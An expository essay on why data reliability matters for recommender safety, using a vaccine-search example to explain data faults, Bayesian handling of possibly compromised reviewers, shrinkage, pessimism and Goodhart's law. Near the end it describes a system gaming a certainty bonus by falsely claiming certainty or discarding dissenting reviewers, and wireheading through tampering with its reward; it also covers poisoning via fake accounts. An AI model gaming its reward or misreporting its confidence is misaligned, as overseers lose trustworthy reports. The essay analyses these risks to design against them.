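# Reliable data as a safety requirement for AI, and how data quality should shape what a recommender outputs

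## The data a recommender learns from, and the ways they can be wrong

A recommender is an algorithm that chooses which items, such as videos, posts, products or news stories, to show each user of a service. It uses data, mostly records of what people did on the service before. A recommender can do harm because its designers gave it a bad goal, but wrong data can also lead it to do harm even when its goal is decent and it works as designed. Data reliability, the extent to which recorded data reflect what people take them to measure, is therefore a question of safety as well as engineering quality.

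YouTube has written that recommendations drive more viewing on its platform than subscriptions or searches do, and that its recommendation system learns every day from over 80 billion pieces of information. Google's AI-written summaries also use YouTube as a source. TechSpot reported that when the search-marketing firm SE Ranking examined 50,807 health searches in Berlin, these summaries cited YouTube more often than any hospital network or health ministry, though YouTube made up only 4.43 percent of all citations.

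A woman with a vaccination appointment next week might search a video platform to find out whether the vaccine is safe. The matching videos include a health agency's ninety-second answer, a doctor's eight-minute talk, and a forty-minute film that falsely alleges the manufacturer hid deaths. The first screen has room for a handful of results, and the recommender must decide which to show, and in what order, using only the records it has.

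Health searches return misinformation at rates that vary widely with topic and wording. *Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions* (2024), an audit of YouTube search in the United States and South Africa in early 2023, found COVID-19 misinformation in 31.55 percent of top-ten results. Results differed by topic. Searches on the virus as a biological weapon kept returning misinformation, while searches on claims about vaccine contents returned videos that opposed the misinformation. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) used 30 new accounts to search TikTok for information about breast cancer. Among queries for people who had noticed a symptom, those about alternative medicine returned misinformation in 54.1 percent of relevant results, 8.6 times the rate for clinically worded queries. The accounts had no history, so the gap came from the wording and not from personalization.

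### From one viewer's click to the next viewer's screen

Before the woman types anything, the platform has logged which videos it showed to people who made similar searches, which ones they opened and how long they stayed. On a help page about search ranking, YouTube lists three main elements. Relevance covers how well a video's title, tags, description and content match the query. Engagement includes the video's watch time from people who made the same query. Quality refers to signals that a channel is expert and trustworthy on the topic. The user's own search and watch history may count too, if she has left it switched on.

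Large recommenders work in stages because no model can evaluate every video in detail in the fraction of a second before the results appear. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes a system in which one model picks out candidates and a second ranks them. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) reports live experiments on YouTube, where the first stage cut roughly a hundred million videos to a few hundred.

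Both stages depend on prediction, which a model learns through training. The model's parameters are numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. For each past case, training compares the model's prediction with what the user did, then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This process repeats over hundreds of millions of cases.

A model that YouTube now uses to find candidates for its recommendations (though not for its search results) makes this concrete. He, Heldt and colleagues (2025), in *PLUM*, adapted a language model so that it reads a user's recent watches, about a hundred of them in one of their studies, and predicts the next video. Write *p* for the probability that the model gave to the video which the user in fact clicked. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is then

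loss = −*r* · log *p*

If the model gave the clicked video a probability of 1 percent, −log *p* is about 4.6; at 50 percent it is about 0.7. The factor *r* is a reward, a number that scores how good an outcome was. He and colleagues call their reward handcrafted, meaning that the designers decide how much each click is worth. Clicks with a higher reward change the parameters more. (To save computation, they draw more training examples from the high-reward clicks instead of multiplying by *r*.) The formula has no term for whether the video was true, so truth can enter it only if someone finds a way to include it in *r*.

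To rank posts, the code that xAI has published for X's feed predicts how likely the user is to respond to each post in various ways, then adds up those probabilities with a weight for each. YouTube's 2016 paper, as quoted by Tubefilter (2017), describes scoring videos by a simple function of expected watch time per display, because ranking by clicks favoured deceptive titles. In the 2019 experiments, the system was set to maximise engagement summed over a user's later visits. It discounted outcomes at later visits by a factor of γ^(Δ*t*/*c*), where Δ*t* is the time between visits and *c* sets the time scale. With γ at 0.9 and *c* at one day, a minute of viewing three days from now counts as about 0.73 of a minute today.

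When the results appear, the woman opens the film and watches 25 minutes of it. The log gains a row with her query, the video and the watch time. After the next round of training, the film ranks slightly higher for the next anxious person who asks a similar question. The health agency's clip, which was fortieth on the list, gains no row because nobody saw it.

On medical questions, YouTube supplements behavioural data with human judgments. It says that human evaluators rate how authoritative or misleading videos are, that it consults experts including doctors, and that a model trained on the ratings extends them to the whole platform. Some health searches also bring up a shelf of videos from what YouTube calls authoritative health sources. But the evaluators' ratings are also data that can be wrong, and the model can miss misleading videos. YouTube says that someone watching COVID-19 vaccine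 videos will not see misleading ones next, but only "to the extent that our system can detect them".

### Hoang's five steps

In *A Roadmap for the Value-Loading Problem*, Lê Nguyên Hoang (2018) tried to lay out the whole design of a system that really served its users, including where the data would come in. The value-loading problem is how to get human values into an AI system. In his February 2020 revision, Hoang instead uses the term robust alignment, which means making a system pursue what people want even when data are wrong, conditions change or someone attacks it. He splits the work into five steps, illustrated here with the vaccine search.

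1. *Data collection.* Gather the records: the videos, the viewing logs, survey answers, reports of side effects from medical agencies.
2. *Inferring the state of the world.* Work out from the records what is probably the case. Is the film's allegation true? Are its views genuine? Is the person searching frightened, or writing a school essay?
3. *Scoring desirability.* Judge how good each of the likely states is by people's preferences. An evening that ends with the woman correctly informed should score above one that ends with her frightened by a falsehood.
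4. *Designing rewards.* Turn the scores into the number that the decision-making part will try to maximise. (The reward can also pay it for improving its own data.)
5. *Choosing actions.* Pick the videos that earn the most reward.

Hoang wants the first step to produce plentiful, relevant and reliable data. He does not think the internet alone can supply them, because it contains fake news, fraudulent entries, misleading videos, hacked posts and corrupted files. He therefore calls for investment in data collection, such as satellite imagery, which researchers have used to estimate poverty and farm output where official statistics are sparse. He also suggests cryptographic methods for storing critical information and tracing its origin, and warns of the harm to privacy.

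Errors at this point matter so much because each later step works on what the previous one hands over. Suppose the cover-up film gains ten thousand full-length views overnight. Hoang would have the second step weigh the rival explanations by Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a theory *T* once the data *D* are in:

P(*T* | *D*) = P(*D* | *T*) · P(*T*) / P(*D*)

In an invented example, one such film in fifty has a campaign of fake accounts behind it. A campaign produces a burst like this half the time, and ordinary interest produces one in two hundred times. The probability of a campaign is then 0.02 × 0.5 divided by (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.005), or about 67 percent. If the log also shows that nearly all these accounts are a week old, and that is fifty times likelier under a campaign, the probability rises to 99 percent. If the account ages were never recorded, better inference cannot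 raise the probability above 67 percent. If somebody has falsified the ages, the recommender can do the arithmetic correctly and still mistake the campaign for ordinary interest.

Because of this mistake, the third step scores a world in which thousands of people sought the film out, the fourth computes a reward from that score, and the fifth chooses videos to earn that reward. Hoang assumes that this last, decision-making step has all the same data and draws inferences in much the same way, so in his design it provides no independent check. The videos it chooses then produce the next batch of records.

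In Hoang's roadmap, the second step is meant to correct errors in the data before they affect the decision. It should compare sources as a good journalist would, expect that some have been tampered with, and never fully trust a single theory. An error can still get through if nothing else in the collected data contradicts it. The roadmap is a proposal with no experiment behind it, and Hoang expects it to contain gaps and "false good ideas". It is still useful for examining real systems, which tend to combine the middle steps. In the *PLUM* model, a logged click is both the evidence about the world and, through the handcrafted reward, the measure of what is desirable, which leaves very little opportunity to catch a mistake between the log and the decision.

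### Five faults

"Bad data" covers several different troubles, and what helps against one may do nothing for another.

*Random error* consists of mistakes with no consistent direction. One viewer leaves the doctor's talk running while she answers the door, and another likes it but loses her connection after a minute. Recommenders' data contains many such mistakes because they rely on implicit feedback, which is behaviour such as clicks and watch time that they treat as a sign of what users want. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, Sodhani's (2021) summary of the 2016 paper, explains that explicit statements of satisfaction are too sparse to train on alone. Random errors tend to cancel when many views are averaged. If individual watch times have a standard deviation of four minutes, the mean of 100 views will typically be off by 0.4 minutes and the mean of 10,000 by 0.04.

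*Selection bias* arises when the recorded cases differ systematically from the cases that matter. YouTube asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and most do not answer. Suppose 10,000 people watch an anti-vaccine film. A thousand of them already distrust vaccines, would give it five stars, and answer the survey one time in five. The other nine thousand would give it two stars and answer one time in fifty. The platform receives 200 fives and 180 twos, an average of about 3.6, when the average over everyone who watched would be 2.3. YouTube trains a model to predict the missing answers and checks its predictions against answers kept out of the training. This is good practice, but those answers also come from people who respond to surveys, so the check cannot show how the people who don't respond differ from them.

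A *poor proxy* can mislead a recommender even when every record is exact. A proxy is a quantity that is easy to record and stands in for the one that matters, such as watch time for benefit to the viewer. The agency's clip can add at most ninety seconds of watch time even if it settles the woman's question for good, while the film can add forty minutes by unsettling her. YouTube found in 2011 that clicks did not mean people watched the video. It introduced watch time the next year, and views fell by 20 percent. It later added surveys because people also stayed up late watching videos they did not value. Two reasonable proxies can disagree about the same recommendations. When He and colleagues compared their new model with the old one on long videos, viewers spent 28 percent less time per view on the new model's choices but watched a 32 percent larger fraction of each. Popularity can also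 be a poor proxy in health. Corey Basch, a public health researcher, told Scientific American that official organisations' videos tend to draw far fewer views than those of creators whom a community already trusts.

*Poisoning* means deliberately placing misleading data where a system will learn from it. Someone who wants the film at the top might use fake accounts, which one party controls but which appear to belong to separate people, to make it look like the video that worried searchers prefer. Hoang expects more poisoning as recommenders grow in influence, because there will be more to gain from manipulating their data. Unlike the other faults, poisoning involves someone who chooses the errors and can do so with the platform's defences in mind.

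Finally, data that were once right can go *out of date*. A video from a vaccine's first months may have years of watch time behind it, while one that explains last week's change in the official advice has a day's worth. Platforms work hard to keep their models current on what people click. He et al. keep training their model on new engagement data mixed with older records, and in one study they trained on seven days of viewing and tested on the eighth. But recent clicks don't show whether a video's medical content is current.

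Real logs contain a mix of these faults, and it can be unclear which one affects a given entry. A video may have no comments because it didn't interest viewers or because its creator turned comments off. PPC Land reported that a YouTube director told an interviewer his team took care not to mistake disabled comments for a lack of interest.

Which of these will more data cure? Let μ be the quantity that one actually wants to know, and let *x̄* be the average of *n* independent records. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

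E[(*x̄* − μ)²] = *b*² + σ²/*n*

Here σ² measures the random scatter of single records, and *b* is the bias, the gap between their long-run average and the truth. Collecting more records of the same kind shrinks σ²/*n* but doesn't change *b*, so of the five faults it reduces only random error. With a hundred times as many viewers, the survey above would still report 3.6, but with a much smaller margin of error. That is arguably worse, because the wrong figure would look better supported. Similarly, exact watch times from another million people would still show only how long people watched.

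More data reduces the bias from poisoning only if fake records grow more slowly than honest ones. If fake accounts make up 5 percent of the records however large the dataset gets, the bias stays, but if their number is fixed while the number of honest viewers grows, the bias shrinks. Newer records do correct for out-of-date ones, but they are no longer data of the same kind, and somebody has to decide when to stop counting the old ones. Even random errors average out only if they are independent. If a bug in one television app logs paused videos as playing, it adds the same error to every record it affects, and averaging will not remove it.

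### Accurate data and the wrong goal

Suppose now that all five faults are gone, so that the recommender can predict without error what the woman will do and what each video will do to her. Its reward is watch time. It correctly predicts that she would watch the agency's clip for one minute, the doctor's talk for five and the film for nineteen. It also correctly predicts that the film would leave her believing something false and that she would miss her appointment. It still recommends the film, because she would watch it longest and a missed appointment does not affect the reward.

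Worse data might have served her better, because if the platform's estimates had been so noisy that the talk and the film often changed places, she would sometimes have seen the doctor first. Better prediction removes those lucky errors. Reliable data are therefore necessary for a safe recommender but not sufficient, since they make a system better at whatever its reward specifies. Hoang makes the general point with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and argues that a capable system will find ways its designers did not foresee to raise any proxy.

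How much this matters depends on how much watch time differs from benefit, and YouTube disputes that the difference is large. It says it has no evidence that borderline content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules, is more engaging on average than other content. It also reports that when it demoted tabloid-style videos, total watch time rose by 0.5 percent over two and a half months. YouTube is reporting on itself, but its claims seem plausible. If they are right, a recommender with better data on the average viewer would often gradually recommend the cover-up film less, even if nobody instructed it to.

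But a recommender chooses for individual viewers, not the average one. According to the same account, surveys show that only a very small portion of viewers find borderline content satisfying. A recommender that maximised watch time with perfect information would identify those viewers and reliably recommend the film only to them, so it would reach the people most inclined to believe it while the platform's averages still looked excellent.

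YouTube's remedy was to change what the system aims at. It says it does not want to recommend flat-earth videos even to viewers who are thoroughly satisfied with them, and it lets evaluators' judgments override clicks, watch time and survey scores. After it began demoting borderline videos in 2019, US watch time of such videos from recommendations outside people's subscriptions fell by 70 percent. More accurate engagement data would not have produced that drop, because the engagement was real. But the new aim needs its own data. A timer can record watch time, but someone has to judge whether a video misleads, using evidence that may be biased, planted or outdated.

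## What a recommender should output when its data are unreliable

Suppose the platform no longer aims to increase watch time and instead wants the woman to end the evening correctly informed. It still doesn't know whether the forty-minute film is accurate. The film has favourable reviews, but some may come from its promoters, and showing her nothing would also have consequences. Decision theory divides this problem into two steps. The recommender first estimates the probability of each state of the world, allowing for the chance that its data are wrong. It then picks the output with the best average result, weighting each possible result by its probability.

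### A reviewer who may be dishonest

In an invented case, the recommender starts with a probability of 0.5 that a video is accurate. Honest reviewers praise 90 percent of accurate videos and 20 percent of misleading ones. A compromised reviewer, whom somebody has paid or whose account somebody has stolen, praises everything. Write *A* for "the video is accurate", + for a favourable review and *h* for the probability that the reviewer is honest. Bayes' rule, averaged over the two kinds of reviewer, gives

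P(*A* | +) = (0.9*h* + 1 − *h*) / [(0.9*h* + 1 − *h*) + (0.2*h* + 1 − *h*)] = (1 − 0.1*h*) / (2 − 0.9*h*)

The prior of 0.5 appears in every term and cancels. One favourable review raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.82 if the reviewer is certain to be honest, but only to 0.61 if the reviewer is honest with probability 0.5. At *h* = 0 it stays at 0.5, because the reviewer would have praised the video whatever it contained.

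Showing the woman an accurate video has a payoff of +1, a misleading one −3, and a safe default, such as the health agency's clip, 0. If *p* is the probability that the video is accurate, showing it is worth *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3 on average, which is positive only when *p* exceeds 0.75. By the formula above, *p* reaches 0.75 when *h* ≈ 0.87. A review from someone who is honest four times in five is therefore not enough, since it raises the probability to only 0.72. A recommender that assumed every reviewer was honest would calculate an average gain of 0.27 each time it showed the video. If half of the reviewers are compromised, it actually loses 0.55 on average.

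The answer depends on *h*, which someone has to estimate. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) shows why a good estimate matters, using tests of memory in AI agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps). When every incoming claim was given the same reliability, Bayesian updating scored 67.1, while simply believing the latest claim scored 73.5. When the reliabilities matched how far each source deserved trust, Bayesian updating scored 100 and believing the latest claim scored 74.3. A video platform will rarely have reliabilities that good, so the 100 is best read as an upper limit.

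When a report's source is in doubt, how surprising the report is also matters. Under complete trust, only the ratio of the two likelihoods matters, so a rare signal and a common one with the same ratio should change belief equally. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) gives the example of a text message asking for money. From a family member, it makes the recipient worry about them, but from an acquaintance, who would hardly ever send such a message, it suggests a scam. The same applies to reviews. Suppose that honest reviewers review only one obscure video in a hundred, while a compromised one reviews whatever it is paid to review. With *h* at 0.5, a favourable review of an obscure video then raises the probability only from 0.5 to 0.502.

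### Many reports and one point of failure

The natural response to a doubtful review is to collect more of them. Whether that works depends on whether the reviewers fail separately or together. Suppose that all the reviews reach the platform through one website, which is either honest or wholly under the promoters' control, with a probability of 0.5 for each. After *n* unanimous favourable reviews,

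P(*A* | *n* favourable) = (1 + 0.9ⁿ) / (2 + 0.9ⁿ + 0.2ⁿ)

| Unanimous favourable reviews | All surely honest | Each with its own 0.5 chance of being compromised | One shared 0.5 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.818 | 0.613 | 0.613 |
| 2 | 0.953 | 0.715 | 0.635 |
| 3 | 0.989 | 0.799 | 0.632 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.909 | 0.614 |
| 20 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 0.529 |

Three reviewers who are each as likely crooked as honest can justify showing the video, provided they fail separately. If they share one point of failure, no number of them can. The probability peaks at 0.635 and then sinks back towards 0.5, because honest reviewers would have disagreed now and then, even about an accurate video. After five unanimous reviews, the probability that the website is compromised has risen from 0.5 to 0.77, and after twenty it is 0.94. A single unfavourable review among the five would change everything.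 The compromised website never criticises, so the criticism proves that it is honest, and the four favourable reviews then push the probability of accuracy to 0.98. (Promoters who understood this would include a little criticism of their own.)

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) calculates the same effect for police line-ups. Based on earlier experiments, it uses a 52 percent chance that a witness picks out a guilty suspect and about a 13 percent chance that a witness picks out an innocent one. It assumes that a badly run line-up makes 90 percent of witnesses pick the suspect regardless of guilt. If only one line-up in a hundred is bad in this way, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt from 50 to 95 percent. If one in ten thousand is bad, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. The paper also cites a precedent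 in ancient Jewish law, under which a court that unanimously condemned a defendant to death had to acquit him.

A blog post whose title also begins *Too good to be true* called these conclusions mostly reasonable but a bit exaggerated, and suggested that they may depend heavily on an assumption of independence. That seems fair, since Gunn and colleagues note that if a failed test still carries a little information about the truth, confidence falls at first and then climbs again as results accumulate. Confidence can also rise at first and then fall as favorable reviews accumulate. Suppose the compromised website praises every misleading video but only 80 percent of accurate ones, because its owners care most about promoting falsehoods. The probability that the video is accurate is then 0.48 after five unanimous reviews and 0.12 after twenty.

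Independent reports that agree can be stronger evidence together than the same reports considered separately. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) describes two eyewitnesses who separately tell the same unusual story. Either account alone might look invented, but two liars would be unlikely to invent the same odd details. A recommender therefore needs to know where its reports came from as well as what they contain. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) calculates the correct beliefs for six reports from two sources. When one source's reports always agree, its second and third reports add nothing. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) points out that mistaking a repeated report for a new observation counts the same evidence twice, and that the opposite mistake discards evidence.

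Adding more judges doesn't necessarily fix this. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), several AI agents read one shared feed, and the group still accepted rumours more than half the time, whether it decided by majority vote or passed the question to a judge with access to the original material. As a remedy, the paper suggests recording which evidence supports each conclusion and which links an agent added itself.

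### What a check is worth

Suppose the platform can pay a doctor to watch the film and settle whether it is accurate before anyone sees it. Without the check, the best it can do is show the film if 4*p* − 3 is positive and the default otherwise. With the check, it shows the film only if it is accurate, which is worth *p* on average. The check is therefore worth

*p* − max(0, 4*p* − 3) = min(*p*, 3(1 − *p*))

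The value of a doctor's review is 0.61 per display at *p* = 0.61, but only 0.06 at *p* = 0.98. It is highest, at 0.75, when the video and the default have equal expected value. A platform with few doctors should send them borderline videos rather than those it is already nearly sure about. It should also favour videos that many people will see, because one review settles the question for every display.

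The recommender could instead investigate the reviewer. A reviewer that began at *h* = 0.5 has a 0.35 probability of being honest after one favourable review. Learning that the reviewer is honest would raise the film's probability to 0.82 and make showing the film worth 0.27, while learning that the reviewer is compromised would leave the recommender with the default. For this one film, the investigation is therefore worth about 0.35 × 0.27, or 0.10, which is much less than the doctor's verdict is worth. But the finding also applies to everything else the reviewer has reviewed.

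### Why the top score is usually too high

Random error causes problems even when everyone is honest. A recommender that estimates the value of many videos and shows the one with the highest estimate will tend to choose a video it has overestimated, even if each estimate is unbiased on its own. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. If three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option will on average be worth 0.85 less than estimated.

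Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, but by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their (2007) *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* traced an error to their simulation. When the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, even though the best option wins 73 percent of the time. Disappointment also grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* compares three options with thirty. For equal options, the average highest estimate rises from 0.85 standard deviations with three to 2.04 with thirty. With a thousand, which is still far fewer than a recommender chooses from, it would be 3.24.

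The remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average, and to pull hardest where the evidence is thin. Statisticians call this shrinkage. Let *θ* be the rating that a video would get if everyone rated it, and suppose that across all videos *θ* follows a normal distribution with mean *m* and variance *τ*². The average *x̄* of *n* independent ratings then scatters around *θ* with variance *σ*²/*n*. Bayes' rule combines the two by weighting each in inverse proportion to its variance:

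adjusted score = (*m*/*τ*² + *n x̄*/*σ*²) / (1/*τ*² + *n*/*σ*²) = *m* + *w*(*x̄* − *m*), where *w* = *n* / (*n* + *σ*²/*τ*²)

With a prior mean of 4.0 stars, a prior variance of 0.09 and a rating variance of 1, the ratio *σ*²/*τ*² is about 11, so the prior counts for as much as eleven ratings. A video with an average of 4.9 from 4 ratings has a weight *w* of 0.26 and an adjusted score of 4.24. A video with an average of 4.6 from 400 ratings has a weight of 0.97 and an adjusted score of 4.58, so it moves ahead. If the prior is right, this adjustment removes the expected disappointment altogether. The adjusted score is the average true value of all videos with that record, and the choice of the highest score depends only on the records, so the winner's true value will on average equal its adjusted score.

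A retrospective blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), describes both the Bayesian correction and one that works by simulation. The simulation repeats the whole choice many times on made-up data to measure how far the winner falls short of its estimate, and the real estimate is then corrected by that amount. Platforms also face the curse when they compare versions of a product in online experiments, because the versions they choose to launch tend to look better than they are. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem.

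Shrinkage corrects random error but not organised dishonesty, which it can even reward. If 400 fake accounts each give the film five stars, the formula assigns their ratings a weight of 0.97 and the film a score of 4.97, because it wrongly treats the ratings as independent. If the ratings also share an error with variance *c*², the variance of their average is *c*² + *σ*²/*n*. With *c*² at 0.09, the same 400 ratings would have a weight of 0.49 and the film a score of 4.49. Estimating *c*² is hard because it requires working out how much a crowd of accounts might err together.

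### Pessimism about options with little data

Shrinkage starts a video with no ratings at the average score, but a more cautious rule gives it a lower score because it is unknown. Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions that bring reward. In offline reinforcement learning, the system has to learn from records of past choices without trying anything new. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analyse what goes wrong when the system takes the action with the best average in the log. An action that appears only once or twice can have a very high average by luck, so the system may choose it only because the log contains so little data about it.

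Their solution is to subtract from each estimate a margin for its uncertainty before choosing. A short argument shows why it helps in the simplest case, a single choice. Write *μ*(*a*) for the true value of action *a*, *μ̂*(*a*) for its estimate, and Γ(*a*) for a margin large enough that, with high probability, no estimate is off by more than its margin. Let *â* be the action with the highest *μ̂* − Γ, and *a*\* the one that is truly best. Then

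*μ*(*â*) ≥ *μ̂*(*â*) − Γ(*â*) ≥ *μ̂*(*a*\*) − Γ(*a*\*) ≥ *μ*(*a*\*) − 2Γ(*a*\*)

The first and last steps use the fact that the margins hold, and the middle step uses the fact that *â* scored highest. The loss is at most twice the margin on the best action, however many bad actions have little data, because a lack of data can no longer make a bad action score highest. Jin and colleagues prove the corresponding result for long sequences of decisions. They also show that, in one standard class of problems, no other method could do much better with the same data.

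Subtracting a margin of two standard errors lowers the 4.9 from 4 ratings to 3.9 and the 4.6 from 400 ratings to 4.5. A system that is free to experiment often adds the margin instead, which gives 5.9 and 4.7, and recommends the little-known video to learn about it. Jin and colleagues point out that their penalty is this exploration bonus with its sign flipped. Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2022), in *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank*, applied pessimism to recommenders by ranking lists by cautious estimates of their value. They report that this beat methods that ignored uncertainty and methods that reweight the log to correct for who was shown what.

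The proof by Jin and colleagues requires every outcome in the log to come from the real environment, though whoever collected the log may have chosen the actions in any way, even a hostile one. The guarantee therefore covers thin data but not falsified data. A pessimistic recommender would mark the film down while it had four ratings, but would stop doing so once the promoters had supplied four hundred fake ones.

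### When the errors have heavy tails

How much the highest scores mislead also depends on how often very large errors occur. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the measure that a system maximises as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the true goal and *ξ* is an error independent of it. They study how the correlation between *M* and *G* changes as one selects an ever smaller top fraction by *M*.

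If both the true value and the error follow normal distributions, the correlation falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. When the overall correlation is 0.99, their approximation suggests that trouble starts at roughly the top one in fifty billion. Power-law errors have heavy tails, meaning that huge errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. With such errors, if the goal has a limited range, say from 0 to 1, then past some point a higher score goes with a *lower* true value. To score above 3, a worthless video needs an error of at least 3, while a perfect one needs only 2. But the amount by which the error exceeds this minimum grows, on average, in proportion to the minimum itself. In one of their cases (a decay power of 3.5), worthless videos that score above 3 have an average score of 5, compared with 4.33 for perfect ones.

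El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule of thumb from this: with a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, one should select no more strictly than the top 49 percent. With 0.99 the limit is the top 14 percent, and safely choosing the top 1 percent takes a correlation of 0.99995. YouTube's first stage alone is far more selective than any of these limits. Taken literally, the rule would forbid recommenders, but it depends on particular assumptions about the goal and the errors. If the goal also has a heavy tail and the error's tail is sufficiently thinner, the measure is excellent for selecting the top items. In an example where the error has a heavier tail, problems start only when selecting about the top one in four million. The harm is also limited in the limited-range case, where extreme selection by *M* ends up no worse than choosing at random.

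Maximising an unreliable measure can give worse results than choosing at random if the size of the errors depends on the true value of the goal. In one constructed example, the errors average zero at every level of the goal but have the heaviest tails where the goal is worst. Maximising the measure then drives the expected value of the goal towards minus infinity. Something milder could plausibly happen with health videos if false cures attract both the most devoted viewers and the most organised promotion.

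They also simulated a toy recommender whose user grows attached to whatever it has shown. The measure used to choose among 100,000 candidate algorithms underestimated this attachment by a factor of ten, but its correlation with the goal was still 0.8. The best available algorithm scored 56,539 on the goal, while the one that the measure ranked highest scored 986. They don't consider this compelling evidence about practice, which is right for a simulation with one number per video. But it does show that a measure can have a high average correlation with the goal and still give a terrible result at the very top of its ranking, which is where a recommender chooses from.

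Ordinary shrinkage cannot fix this, because it shrinks all scores based on the same number of ratings by the same fraction. If the true values are normal and the errors have power-law tails, Bayes' rule shrinks moderate scores a little and discounts extreme ones almost completely. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest stopping the optimisation early or combining several measures with independent errors. They warn that a plain average is as heavy-tailed as the most heavy-tailed measure in it, a problem the regularised median described later is meant to avoid. They leave open how much a company should spend on improving its measures.

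### What to put on the screen

At a probability of 0.61, the default is a better choice than the film, but the recommender has options besides putting one of them at the top of the page.

A *cautious ranking* would move the film down to fortieth place. Fewer people would see it, but each display would still lose 0.55 on average. Moving items down works better when the doubt is about how good an item is, such as whether a good talk deserves 4.6 stars or 4.2, than when a video may be false.

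A *safe default* stays safe only if someone keeps it up to date. If the official advice changed last week and the agency's clip is now slightly misleading, so that showing it is worth −0.2, the film needs a probability of only 0.70 to be the better choice. A health agency can also be wrong, especially early in an outbreak.

If the recommender shows several views side by side and the woman picks between the film and the agency's clip at random, the average result is −0.27, which is still worse than showing the clip alone. Several views help when she can use something the recommender lacks, such as her own medical history or values. She often can when deciding whether to have an optional travel vaccine, where people reasonably differ over small risks, but mostly can't when judging whether a manufacturer hid deaths. Promoters can also fake a "view" as easily as a rating.

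A *stated uncertainty* might be a label saying that nobody has verified the film. Suppose, optimistically, that the label makes viewers wary enough to cut the harm of a misleading video from 3 to 1, and the benefit of an accurate one from 1 to 0.8. The threshold for showing the film then falls from 0.75 to 0.56, and showing it with the label is worth about +0.10. If viewers ignore the label, the harm, benefit and threshold stay the same as without it.

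A *question to the user* can settle what she wants to know. The best video depends on whether she wants to learn about side effects, for example, or check a claim she heard from a friend. But she searched because she doesn't know whether the film is accurate, so the recommender has to get that information from someone else or *abstain* and make no recommendation. Hoang argues that an algorithm should measure its confidence in its decisions and request help when it is very unsure. His reason is that a system making billions of decisions a day gets thousands wrong even if it is right 99.9999 percent of the time. If the recommender abstains, the woman may go to another site with worse results, so abstaining makes most sense where the platform has no trusted default.

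Finally, the platform could run a *small trial*. Showing the film to a hundred people would lose about 55 on average, and if the trial revealed whether the film was accurate, knowing that would gain about 61,000 over the next hundred thousand displays. But such a trial mostly records what people watched and whether they liked it, which is nearly all the platform needs to know about a comedy but very weak evidence of whether a vaccine film is accurate. The hundred viewers would also bear the risk. The doctor's check gives a better answer without misinforming anybody.

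### Rewarding a system for reliable data

All of these calculations assume that the recommender reports its uncertainty honestly and has some reason to reduce it. Hoang's roadmap would supply that reason through the reward. The step that designs rewards would give the decision-making step a higher reward when the collected data are more reliable, and a lower one when the inference step reports great uncertainty about the world. The decision-making step would then have an incentive to direct resources towards better data and better computation. Hoang wants the system to gain from having its flaws corrected, so that it avoids wireheading, in which a system obtains reward by tampering with how its reward is calculated. Without some such incentive, a capable system might obtain reward more easily by corrupting its own data than by serving people.

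A bonus for reported certainty rewards the appearance of reliable data, which is the sort of proxy that fails when a system is optimized for it. Suppose the system states a probability *q* that the film is accurate, and its bonus grows with the distance of *q* from 0.5, from nothing at 0.5 to 1 at complete certainty. An honest statement of 0.61 earns about 0.23, while a false claim of certainty earns 1. The system could also increase its bonus without lying outright, by discarding the reviewers who disagree with the rest so that the remaining data look consistent.

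Forecasters usually fix this by scoring the stated probability, *q*, against what turns out to be true. The system receives a penalty of (1 − *q*)² if the film proves accurate and *q*² if it proves misleading. If its real belief is *p*, its expected penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², and setting the derivative to zero shows that this is smallest at *q* = *p*. At a belief of 0.61, the expected penalty is 0.24 for reporting that belief honestly and 0.39 for claiming certainty. This keeps what was good in Hoang's idea, because an honest system's expected penalty is *p*(1 − *p*), which shrinks as better evidence moves *p* towards 0 or 1.

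The proposal works only if someone establishes the truth in at least a sample of cases, and the system cannot influence the verdicts or the choice of cases. If the verdicts come from the compromised reviewer, the system will learn to predict that reviewer's verdicts. If the system can choose its cases, it may stick to topics with plentiful evidence and neglect rare diseases. It could also make its data about people more reliable by making the people more predictable, as happened with the toy recommender's user. Hoang acknowledges part of the difficulty when he writes that estimating how well each component performs is an open problem, and that work on reliability takes resources from the things people want. The proposal seems to create the right incentive, but nobody has shown how to build it into a large recommender.

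### The price of caution

With the threshold at 0.75, the recommender withholds every video that has a 61 percent chance of being accurate. Out of a hundred such videos, it withholds 61 accurate ones to keep out 39 misleading ones. The payoffs justify this, because recommending all hundred would give a total of 61 − 3 × 39 = −56. But the makers of the 61 accurate videos lose viewers through no fault of their own, and viewers miss accurate videos.

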